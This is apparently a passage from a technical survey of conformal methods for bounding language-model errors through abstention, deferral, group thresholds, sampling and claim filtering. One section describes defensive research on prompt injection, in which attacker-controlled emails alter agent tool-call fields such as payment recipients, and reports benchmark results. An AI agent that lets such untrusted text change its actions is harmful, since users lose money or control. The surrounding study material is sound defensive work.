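A system that never answers meets every error target, so a critic can fairly call a guarantee useless if the system meets it by refusing most questions. Kotte responds by first computing the lowest abstention rate that would meet the target. On NQ Open, even the 72-billion-parameter model had a base risk of 70%, so a 10% target forces it to decline at least two thirds of the questions. The model's high error rate causes that abstention, and a tighter bound would not help. If the minimum is 16% and the system abstains on 73%, a better score could recover most of the lost answers. The calculation has to use the base risk on the questions the system will face, since Kotte's thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers to another dataset.

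This reply identifies the fault but leaves open whether the remaining answers are worth having, which depends on how much harm a mistake does. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) studies a scoring rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering scores at least as well as abstaining, on average, only if the answer is right with probability at least t. The table applies the rule to the system with an AUROC of 0.8, which can answer every question with a 24% error rate or 58% of questions with a 10% error rate.

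| t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score, answering everything | Score, answering 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.40 | 0.00 |

When a wrong answer loses no more points than a right answer gains, this much abstention lowers the score. Jiang proves a related result that, for binary classification learned from noise-free examples, the option to abstain does not improve the best achievable worst-case score when t is at most 0.5. At t = 0.9, the selective system does no better than one that never answers. Its average error is 10%, but the answers just above its threshold are wrong about 22% of the time, so giving them loses points on average.

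### Total error after deferral

In most deployments somebody or something else handles the questions the system declines. *Deferral* means abstaining and then passing the case to a person, another model or a further check. The guarantee covers only what the system answers itself, whereas the user experiences

total error = joint error + abstention rate × the fallback's error rate on deferred cases.

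The last term depends on how well the fallback performs on the deferred cases, which the system selected because they looked hard. In the same example, the system answers 581 of 1,000 questions, 58 of them wrongly, and defers the other 419. It would have answered 182 of those (43%) wrongly.

| Fallback | Error rate on deferred cases | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 10% | 10.0% |
| Tired reviewer | 30% | 18.4% |
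| Weak second model | 50% | 26.8% |

Deferring to the tired reviewer instead of the expert loses more than half of the improvement on the original 24%, and deferring to the weak model is worse than not deferring at all. If the system's error rate on the cases it answers is exactly 10%, total error stays within 10% only when the fallback is wrong on at most 10% of the deferred cases.

A reviewer's accuracy on a random sample of cases may not hold for deferred ones. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred a tenth of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. In a separate experiment, 226 people each sorted 150 galaxy images. Those who saw a very lopsided mix were less accurate on the more common class, whichever it was,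 perhaps because they expected a more even mix and doubted their correct judgments.

Withholding the model's prediction also affects the people who take over. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with clinicians diagnosing pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Hiding predictions that were mostly wrong reduced the overall harm from relying on the AI, but clinicians missed more diagnoses.

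### What a review costs

Chatrath and colleagues used the same accounting to calculate how much review each clinical-audit system needs to reach a combined accuracy of 76%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But Sonnet 5 ranked its errors better and needed review on 29.6% of cases, compared with 39.2% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the target only when every case was reviewed.

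These results assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, but nobody measured their accuracy. The assumption caps the combined accuracy at 90%. At a target of 85%, every system needed review on more than nine in ten cases. GPT-5.5 would have met the 76% target with reviewers who were right 66% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna needed reviewers who were right 89% of the time.

Deferral raises accuracy only if the reviewer beats the model on the deferred cases. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that this can be hard when the model is already good. Their classifier, which predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon, was right on 92.7% of days. They counted a missed warm day as being as bad as 100 reviews, and a false alarm as being as bad as three. With a perfect reviewer, deferring a "safe" prediction is then worthwhile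 if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and deferring a "too warm" prediction is worthwhile if that chance exceeds 33%.

The system deferred on 44% of days, and the classifier alone would have been right on 93% of those. A simulated reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. Better ranking didn't guarantee fewer reviews. A learned risk score had a higher AUROC than plain confidence (0.889 against 0.869) but required more reviews per day (0.57 against 0.42). Yu and colleagues had too few errors to estimate risks near 1% well.

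### Escalating to a stronger model

A fallback model can have its own calibrated threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a cascade of language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer. Mistral-7B judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. The cascade abstains if GPT-4's confidence is below its threshold too. Jung and colleagues set the thresholds by fixed-sequence testing with an exact binomial bound, to keep the rate of disagreement with the human majority below the target across all the comparisons the cascade judges.

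On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement and 500 calibration cases, the cascade judged 56% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold that met the target on the calibration set but left no margin for chance, judged 58% but met the target in only 48% of splits. The margin for chance only slightly reduced the share of comparisons judged here. On chatbot conversations with an 80% target, the cascade judged 78% of comparisons at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 for everything.

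The comparisons on which the cascade abstained were also harder for people. On average, 82% of human annotators agreed with the majority on these comparisons, versus 90% on those the cascade judged. A single person judging the abstained comparisons would therefore disagree with the majority about 18% of the time, well above the target limit of 10%.

### Asking only when help would change the answer

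Low confidence is a poor reason to defer if the fallback would fail too. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) therefore estimates the probability that help would improve the agent's output, and has the agent ask for help when that probability exceeds a threshold. Of the cases where help would improve the output, the method bounds the share that the agent handles alone. Suppose a model makes 240 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and help could fix 100 of them without spoiling any right answers. A 10% bound then leaves at most 10 fixable mistakes, but total error can still reach 15% because help cannot fix the other 140.

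The method adjusts its threshold after each request for help. The agent finds out whether help was useful only by asking, so it also asks in a small, random share of the cases below the threshold. The resulting bound holds for any sequence of cases, with an added margin that shrinks as more cases arise where help matters. Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics with three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They set the target to the miss rate of a model that decides for itself when to ask. At that target, scores learned from a representation of the input led to fewer requests in all 12 combinations of task and model. The help was mostly reliable by design, such as test results or database queries, so the experiments provide little evidence of how the method would work with less reliable help, such as from tired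 reviewers.

### A budget for wrong actions

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a maximum joint error in advance. Three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system finds the most similar past debates, based on the probability of the leading answer and its lead over the next, and computes a lower bound on how often those debates had reached the right answer. If the bound is high enough, the system acts. Otherwise it continues the debate or, after the last round, defers to a person. The guarantee is weaker than a conformal one because it also assumes limits on how much accuracy varies among similar debates and on how much information is lost when each debate is reduced to those two numbers.

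On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, the system answered 71% of questions and was right on 94% of those. Its joint error, the share of all questions that it answered wrongly, was 4.4%, against a declared budget of 38%. That budget was very loose, because the debaters' final answers were wrong only 16% of the time and a system that never deferred would have met it. Such a system would also have met the budgets on the other five benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had picked each budget so that joint error on training data would be at most a tenth of it. A plain confidence threshold, tuned to the same answer rate, was almost exactly as accurate as the system.

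Deferral could still be worthwhile on MMLU-Pro, depending on the reviewer. The system abstained on 29% of the questions, and a reviewer who got 19% of those wrong would bring total error to about 10%.

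## Average guarantees and rare, costly cases

An AI system might answer 2,000 questions, getting 5% of the 1,900 routine ones and 90% of the 100 rare ones wrong. That makes 95 + 90 = 185 mistakes, or 9.25% of all questions, so the system meets a 10% error target without ever abstaining, even though it gets most of the rare questions wrong.

Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control both permit this because they give *marginal guarantees*, which hold on average over all cases. A *conditional guarantee* holds within a stated group of cases. If a group makes up a share p of all cases, a marginal bound of α limits the group's error rate only to α/p. For the rare questions, that is 0.10/0.05, or 200%, which doesn't constrain the error rate because it can't exceed 100% anyway. The system could be wrong on every case in a group whose share is α or less and still meet the marginal bound.

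*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses ranges with 95% coverage to predict how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Every range for patients under 25 could be wrong, as long as the ranges for older patients are right often enough to keep overall coverage at 95%.

Monitoring average coverage may not reveal a large drop on a small group of questions. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, gave four small open-weight models fabricated messages in which other models all chose the same wrong answer. When they did this only for the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident, coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

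### Why no useful method covers every single input

Ideally, each patient's range would have a 95% chance of being right. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no informative method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, when inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average length at almost every input.

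The argument takes an input x and any candidate answer y, and compares two distributions. The first is the real one, and the second is identical except that y is the right answer for every input in a tiny region around x. If a random case falls in that region with probability ε, the chance that any of the n calibration cases does is at most nε, which we can make as small as we like by shrinking the region. The calibration data, and therefore the prediction set at x, are almost always the same under both distributions. A distribution-free guarantee must also hold under the second, so the set must contain y with a probability of essentially 1 − α or more. Since y could be any candidate, the same is true of every candidate.

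For a four-option question at α = 0.10, the set must then contain at least 3.6 options on average, as many as with random scores. The argument also applies to abstention. Suppose that in the second world the system's answer is wrong everywhere near x. To keep joint error at x to 10%, the system can then answer x at most 10% of the time, however easy the question really is. Written questions do not vary continuously, but the argument works almost as well for any question that is very unlikely to appear in the calibration set.

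Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee: coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases. A crude way to achieve this is to run the ordinary procedure with a target error rate of αδ instead of α. To get 95% coverage in every group of at least 10% of patients, the procedure must aim for 99.5% coverage overall, which makes the ranges very wide. Their main theorem shows that no distribution-free method can produce ranges that are essentially narrower on average. "Every group" includes groups nobody would think of in advance, and in effect even the patients with the most extreme outcomes.

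### Separate thresholds for groups fixed in advance

A useful conditional guarantee is possible if the user defines the groups before calibration. *Mondrian conformal prediction*, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, computes a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration cases. The rank argument then applies within each group, so coverage there is at least 1 − α. Conformal risk control works group by group in the same way. With a separate threshold for the rare questions, the system in the opening example would have to abstain on at least 80% of them to keep their joint error at 10%.

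Cut-offs for small groups are less stable. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) applies the Mondrian method to survey groups with 32 to 355 calibration cases. At a 90% target, average coverage is 90.9% in the smallest group and 90.2% in the largest. But the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is 5 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.6 in the largest.

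In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) sorted multiple-choice science questions into easy, medium and hard, and used separate thresholds to decide when language models should abstain. They aimed to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%, both in each group and overall.

| Model | Answer rate, one threshold | Answer rate, separate thresholds | Error among answers, one threshold | Error among answers, separate thresholds |
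|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The error rates were far below the target, so the models abstained more than the overall target required. To make every group meet the target at once, Salem and colleagues divide δ among the groups, which causes part of the extra abstention. For Qwen3-4B, this correction accounted for about 11 of the 37 percentage points lost.

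In this experiment, the groups and the thresholds came from the same confidence score, so a "hard" question was one on which the model's confidence was low. This makes the experiment a weak test for groups such as school subjects or types of user. The theorem also has the same gap as Dong and Shinnou's algorithm, because the method tests 100 thresholds in each group and keeps the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the number of tests.

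### Groups that overlap

Mondrian groups cannot overlap, but a patient can be both over 65 and diabetic. Making a separate group for every combination of traits soon leaves too little data in each group, since ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations.

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead builds the cut-off for each case by adding up one number for every group the case belongs to. A regression chooses these numbers to minimize a total penalty, which is 1 − α for every unit by which a score exceeds its cut-off and α for every unit by which a score falls below it. Suppose α = 0.10 and we slightly raise the number for diabetic patients. Each unit of increase reduces the penalty by 0.9 for every diabetic patient whose score is above the cut-off and adds 0.1 for every one below it. The total penalty is lowest when these changes cancel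 out, which happens when one diabetic patient in ten is above the cut-off. The same proportion holds for every other group at the same time.

The regression includes the new case along with the calibration cases, trying each possible score for it. Exchangeability then extends the balance to the new case, and the coverage within any group G satisfies

1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of G),

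where the upper bound also assumes that the scores vary continuously. With ten groups and 9,999 calibration cases, coverage in a group with a 5% share is at most 2 points above the target. With 999 cases the margin is 20 points, and the bound no longer rules out a set that contains every candidate.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tests this method on predictions about Alzheimer's disease. The method restored coverage in patient subgroups, but its ranges for rare clinical subgroups were typically 1.68 times as wide as those from a single cut-off.

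Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied the approach to short biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of people with Wikipedia pages. A filter deleted low-confidence claims so that, with a chosen probability, at most three false ones remained. With one threshold for everyone, the failure rate varied with page views. Thresholds that adjusted for page views held the failure rate at the target in every group, including the 1.5% of people whose pages had fewer than 100 views in a month. The filter did this by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

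Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed probability vary by case. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee of no false claims required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The stated probabilities are accurate on average, so between 70% and 80% of the answers labelled in that range should contain no false claims. The reader then has to decide whether 63% is good enough for a medical question.

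### Tool calls: the recipient and the message

An AI agent acts through *tool calls*, structured commands whose fields the model fills in. A payment call might have a recipient, an amount and a message. An email that the agent reads may reasonably influence the message, but it should not determine who gets the money. If an attacker uses the email to change the recipient, the mistake does far more harm than an odd message would.

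Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, sort fields into roles, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command and content. A *violation* occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intent and the system lets the new value through. Let V(r) be the violation rate among fields with role r, and p_r the share of all fields that have this role. The overall violation rate is the sum of p_r × V(r) over all roles. No term in this sum can be negative, so if the overall rate is at most α, each term is too, and

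V(r) ≤ α / p_r.

Target fields made up about 12% of all fields in the data, so a 1% overall budget permits violations in up to 1%/0.12, or about 8%, of target fields. Guaranteeing 1% for targets this way would require an overall budget of 0.12%, and the system would also block many harmless message fields.

The alternative is to apply conformal risk control to each role separately. A detector gives each field a suspicion score, and the system allows the field if its score is at or below the threshold for its role. The formula for this threshold is the same as for joint error, except that it counts violations instead of wrong answers and uses only the n_r calibration fields with role r instead of all n cases. Because of the "+1" in the formula, the method cannot guarantee a budget below 1/(n_r + 1), even if it allows no violations in the calibration set. A 1% budget therefore needs at least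 99 calibration fields for that role. The number of target fields ranged from 145 to 531 across models, which is enough.

Credential fields had only 0 to 22 calibration cases per split, and even with 22 cases, the smallest budget that can be guaranteed is 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands under one threshold. They observed no credential violations, but the guarantee covers only the pooled average. By the same formula, if credentials made up 3% of the pool, a 1% budget would permit violations in a third of them.

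### What the role-by-role thresholds cost

Rahman and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents doing tasks such as banking and travel booking. For the results below, the detector compared each field with both the untrusted text and the user's request. When the detector found a suspicious field, the system could reject the call or restore a trusted value.

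| Defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, rejecting calls | Tasks completed, restoring values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Conformal, one overall budget | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold, no guarantee | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal, role by role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The role-by-role thresholds stopped every attack, but rejecting suspicious calls cut the share of completed tasks by almost three quarters. The fixed threshold let a few attacks through but left the agent much more useful. The comparison with the overall budget is uneven because that budget was 10%, while the budget for targets was 1% or 2%. The runs were recordings, so the agents could not try another approach after a call was blocked.

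Some of the paper's other figures rely on a detector score that in effect used the evaluation labels. It measured how closely a field matched the attacker's goal, and the same goal determined whether the field counted as a violation. With this score, a 10% overall budget on GPT-4o led to violations in 10.5% of target fields, compared with none under role-by-role thresholds. A test of several ways to weight the overall loss, at a 1% target budget, also used this score. Each weighting either exceeded the budget, with violation rates as high as 21.2%, or cut completed tasks to 0.4% on one model. The role-by-role method also kept violations low without this score. With the detector from the table and a 2% budget, its average violation rate for targets was at most 0.2% on every model.

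On InjecAgent, a second benchmark, the overall violation rate with GPT-4o-mini and a 10% overall budget was only 2.9%, yet the system let through every target field that an attacker had changed. Using a separate threshold for each role kept target violations at 0%.

V(r) is an average over attacked and unattacked fields. In AgentDojo, 85% to 94% of the target fields were under attack. If only 1% were under attack in deployment, a system could let every attack through and still meet a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues point out that calibrating only on attacked fields avoids this. The bound then holds however rare attacks are, provided they resemble those in the calibration set.

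### Finer groups, fewer cases

Adding groups leaves fewer calibration cases for each threshold. In the table, 1,000 cases are split evenly among the groups, and a total δ of 0.10 is divided among them. The last column shows the minimum number of answers a group needs, if all are correct, to pass a Clopper–Pearson test of the error rate among answers at α = 0.10.

| Groups | Cases per group | Smallest possible joint-error budget | Right answers needed, with no mistakes |
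|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 22 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0% | 44 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.0% | 51 |
| 50 | 20 | 4.8% | 59 |

With 20 groups, each group has 50 cases but needs 51 right answers to pass the test, so even a system that never made a mistake would have to abstain on everything. Merging groups makes the test passable again but gives up the separate guarantees. A developer can keep them by labelling more cases from the rare groups. Each threshold depends only on cases from its own group, so the developer can, for example, collect credential fields at a much higher rate than they occur in use. Until enough credential fields have been labelled, the system must block all of them to keep a separate 1% guarantee for credentials.

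## Free-form text, where the possible answers cannot be listed

Split conformal prediction scores every candidate answer and keeps those at or below the cut-off. This works for a question with four options, but a request for a biography has endlessly many correct answers, and two of them may share hardly any wording. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* that a rule could still define a set, such as all texts within some distance of the model's answer, but nobody could list its members or describe them usefully. Many commercial models also don't provide probabilities for whole answers, so the user can only sample more answers.

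Where probabilities are available, they are a poor confidence score for long texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it shrinks with length. If every word has a probability of 90%, a three-word answer has a probability of 73% and a thirty-word answer 4%, even if both are correct.

Methods for free text therefore calibrate other quantities, such as how closely repeated samples must agree, how many samples to draw, or how many claims to delete.

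### Answering only when samples agree

The threshold rule that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use to bound joint error works with any confidence score. For free text, they propose the *match count*:

1. Generate the model's preferred answer, with the randomness in its word choice switched off.
2. Generate ten more answers to the same question with the randomness switched on.
3. Ask the model to rate how similar each of the ten is to the preferred answer, and count those above a fixed rating.
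4. Give the preferred answer if the count is at least λ, and otherwise say "I don't know".

The prompt in step 3 includes the question because agreement depends on it. "1805" and "1809" agree if the question is about the century but not if it is about the year. The *expected match count* is a version that takes less compute. It prompts the model once for how many of the ten answers match, then averages the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives each. This requires access to those probabilities, but the resulting score can take any value between 0 and 10, not only whole numbers.

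Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested these scores on TriviaQA, which has short answers, and on Temporal Sequences. The puzzles in Temporal Sequences ask when somebody could have visited a place, given where others saw them that day, and Gemini Pro often answered with a full paragraph of reasoning. The table shows abstention rates with the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 puzzles and 800 trivia questions.

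| Dataset and joint-error target | Match count | Expected match count | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | 11% | 12% | 22% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | 41% | 33% | 61% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | 100% | 65% | 54% |

On the long answers, agreement between samples was clearly the better score. On TriviaQA, the system using the match count abstained on 14% of questions at a 20% target and on every question at a 10% target. The count cannot go above 10, and even with λ = 10 the system gave too many wrong answers to meet the 10% target. So for roughly a tenth of the questions or more, Gemini Pro's answer was wrong and all ten further answers matched it.

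This approach cannot distinguish consistent errors from correct answers with the same count. The bound on joint error still holds, because the calibration set also contains such errors and the threshold rises to exclude them. But the higher threshold also excludes the correct answers with that count.

Drawing more samples can make the most frequent answer less reliable. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) shows that more samples improve its reliability only if the right answer is the model's most probable one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer is the most frequent 75% of the time with 11 samples and 98% of the time with 101.

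### Sampling until the set contains a right answer

The model in this example produces the right answer in four samples out of ten, so a method that returns several answers could include it. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) draw answers one at a time and add them to a set. They use the calibration cases to choose a stopping rule, which decides when the set is good enough, and a rejection rule, which discards low-quality samples. The method guarantees that, with high probability, the finished set contains at least one acceptable answer.

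The set can contain several long texts, and the reader doesn't know which is acceptable. Quach and colleagues therefore also identify individual phrases or sentences within the set that are likely to be correct, with a separate statistical guarantee. They tested the method on question answering, summarization and writing radiology reports.

The method can only collect answers that the model produces. Suppose that for 20% of questions, no sample within the sampling limit is right. A set of samples then covers at most 80% of questions, and no stopping rule can raise that to 90%. In the rank calculation, about 20 of 99 calibration cases would have no acceptable sample, so their nonconformity scores would be infinite. At α = 0.10, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, which would also be infinite.

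To reach 90%, the system needs a way to say that the right answer may be missing. In this example, it would have to say so on at least 10% of questions, even if it knew exactly which questions to flag.

### A slot for answers the model never gave

Mouzouni's method, published in February 2026 and revised in November, adds such a warning to the end of a ranked list. The system answers each question ten times, groups answers that mean the same, and ranks the groups by size. An extra slot after the last group stands for "none of the sampled answers". The nonconformity score of a calibration question is the rank of the first acceptable answer, or the rank of the extra slot if no sample was acceptable. Split conformal prediction uses these scores to set a cut-off M, and the system returns the first M entries of each list.

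If ten samples give B seven times and C three times, the list is B, C and then the warning slot. A cut-off of 2 returns {B, C}, and a cut-off of 3 adds the warning. With probability at least 1 − α, the set either contains an acceptable answer or, if no sample was acceptable, includes the warning. The table shows results at α = 0.10 for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Task | Cut-off M | No right answer in 20 samples | Sets with a right answer | Right answer or valid warning | Sets with a warning |
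|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1 | 0.5% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1 | 2.4% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 2 | 15.2% | 83.8% | 98.0% | 88.6% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 2 | 20.8% | 79.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2 | 26.8% | 70.7% | 96.3% | 72.0% |

The guarantee held on every task, but the warning is a bad signal for abstention. On MMLU, warnings on as few as 5% of questions would have been enough to reach 90%, but the method put one on 89%. It also put them on the wrong questions. With a cut-off of 2, the slot enters the set only when the list has one answer ahead of it, which happens when all ten samples agree. The warning therefore appeared on every question where GPT-4.1 gave the same answer ten times, and most of those answers were right. A system that abstained at each warning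 would answer only the questions on which its samples disagreed.

Leaving out the slot would hide the problem. Mouzouni also tried standard scores based on how often each answer appeared. On MMLU, the cut-offs for these scores rose so high that every calibration score passed, which looks like 100% coverage, but the resulting sets contained a right answer only 72% to 84% of the time, depending on the model.

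The most useful output may be the *reliability level*, a single number for a model and a task. It is the number of calibration questions whose most frequent answer was acceptable, divided by n + 1. Across five models it ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4.1 also graded its own answers. The level is an estimate, not a guaranteed minimum, and Mouzouni calculates that it overstates the true accuracy for 40% to 47% of calibration sets. He therefore also reports a 95% lower limit. For GPT-4.1 on HumanEval, the level is 69.9% and the lower limit is 61.4%. These figures can help in deciding whether to deploy a model on a task, but not in deciding which questions the model should decline.

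### Estimating what the samples have missed

A better warning would appear where the samples look incomplete. Noorani and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) allow a prediction set to include the label "Everything Else", which stands for every answer the model has not yet given. They decide when to include it by estimating the *missing mass*, the probability that the right answer is not among the samples.

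The Good–Turing formula estimates the missing mass as the share of samples whose answer appeared exactly once. If ten samples give B seven times, C twice and D once, the estimate is 1/10. If all ten differ, it is 1, and the next sample will probably be new too. If all ten are the same, it is 0.

The missing mass also determines how many samples to draw. Each new sample tends to reduce it by less than the one before, so the method keeps sampling answers to a question until the estimated reduction falls below a limit. The user sets this limit to reach a chosen average, such as ten samples per question. Easy questions then use fewer samples, which leaves more for hard ones.

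To build the set, the method gives each candidate a nonconformity score:

- for a sampled answer, 1 minus its estimated probability;
- for "Everything Else", 2 minus the estimated missing mass.

In the earlier example, estimating probabilities by simple frequencies gives B, C, D and "Everything Else" scores of 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.9. "Everything Else" never scores below 1, so a set includes it only after every sampled answer. As the cut-off rises, "Everything Else" enters the sets of questions with scattered samples first and those with unanimous samples last, whereas Mouzouni's slot enters the unanimous ones first.

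The coverage guarantee holds for any model and any target coverage. This includes the common case where a user wants 90% coverage but the model finds the right answer in a few tries only 60% to 70% of the time. On three open-ended tasks and two language models, Noorani and colleagues report far fewer sets containing "Everything Else" than earlier sampling methods produced. Their proof that the sets are as informative as possible needs a much stronger assumption, that the model produces each answer exactly as often as that answer is right. A model that repeats one wrong answer badly violates this assumption, and its estimated missing mass is 0 even though it never produced the right answer.

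### Deleting doubtful claims

Long answers usually mix true and false claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) deletes the claims most likely to be false and keeps the rest of the model's answer.

The theory of prediction sets also applies here, because each output defines a set of statements. One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "She was born in Bergen in 1847" entails "She was born in Norway". The *entailment set* of an output contains every statement that entails it, and the output is correct exactly when this set contains the full truth, as recorded in some reference text. Deleting a claim makes the output less specific and its entailment set larger. An output with no claims is entailed by every statement, so it is always correct. A guarantee that the set contains the truth is therefore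 a guarantee that the output is correct, and it doesn't require listing the set.

In practice, the method works as follows.

1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims and give each claim a confidence score.
2. Check every claim against the reference.
3. Record the confidence of the highest-scoring *false* claim in each answer. This is the answer's nonconformity score, because a filter has to delete everything up to that level to make the answer correct.
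4. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these scores as the cut-off.
5. In a new answer, delete every claim at or below the cut-off and join the rest into a text.

Suppose a model writes five claims about a little-known composer. The confidence score is the share of ten further samples that support the claim.

| Claim | Confidence | True? | Kept at a cut-off of 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a Norwegian composer | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
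| She was born in Bergen | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| She studied in Leipzig | 0.7 | No | No |
| She wrote two operas | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| She died in 1911 | 0.3 | No | No |

If this is a calibration case, its score is 0.7. With 99 such biographies and α = 0.10, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If the cut-off is 0.8, the filter reduces the text to "She was a Norwegian composer, born in Bergen", removing both false claims and the true one about her operas. No cut-off could keep the claim about her operas and remove the one about Leipzig, because the false claim has the higher confidence score.

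The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, all remaining claims are correct. If the scores have no ties and joining the claims neither adds nor removes any, that probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), as in ordinary split conformal prediction. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. Filtering raised the share of outputs with no false claims from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, and from 75% to 95% on MATH, a set of competition problems. In each case the filter kept most of the claims.

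### Outputs that are correct but useless

Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the cut-off may be so high that outputs become uninformative or empty. An empty output counts as correct, so the guarantee has the same weakness as a bound on joint error. If the filter empties 40% of outputs and 10% of all outputs contain a false claim, then one in six of the non-empty outputs contains a false claim.

The guarantee also does not account for information lost when claims are deleted. If a biography says that a politician stood trial for fraud and that the jury acquitted her, a filter might delete only the acquittal, leaving a statement that is true but badly misleading. Xu and colleagues similarly object to defining correctness by entailment, because incomplete or misleading answers can pass.

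Deletions can also leave the text hard to read. A developer can ask a language model to rewrite what remains, but Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, note that this may introduce new false claims. The guarantee covers the rewritten text only if the rewrite adds no false claims, or if the developer calibrates on text that has already been rewritten.

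### Reasoning chains

Claim filtering is most damaging when later claims depend on earlier ones. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of the proof that √2 is irrational, where the step "p² is even" makes sense only if the text still contains the earlier step "p² = 2q²". *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) shows the same failure in a problem about points on a line. The plain filter deleted one of two expressions for the slope but kept the next line, which set the two equal.

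*Coherent factuality* is an alternative to the usual standard that each claim be true by itself. An output meets it if every claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. What counts as background knowledge depends on the task, since a proof that √2 is irrational cannot assume this.

To apply the standard, GPT-4o draws a graph for each answer, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it. For a given threshold, the filter keeps claims whose estimated risk is low enough, then removes any that depend on a discarded claim. For each calibration problem, the method finds how high the threshold can go before the remaining claims stop being coherent, and split conformal prediction uses these values to set a threshold for new problems. On mathematics problems, the outputs were coherent and correct 90% of the time and kept at least 80% of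 the original claims. Calibration that ignored the graph did not reach its target under the stricter standard.

The full guarantee assumes that a claim's listed ancestors in the graph are sufficient to support it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that this held for GPT-4o's graphs in practice, but they cannot enforce it.

A harder problem is that the first steps of a correct proof are also coherent and correct, so a filter can stop three steps before the answer and still count as a success. Someone who asked for the value of p + q would get part of the working but no answer, which amounts to an abstention.

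### Choosing among whole answers

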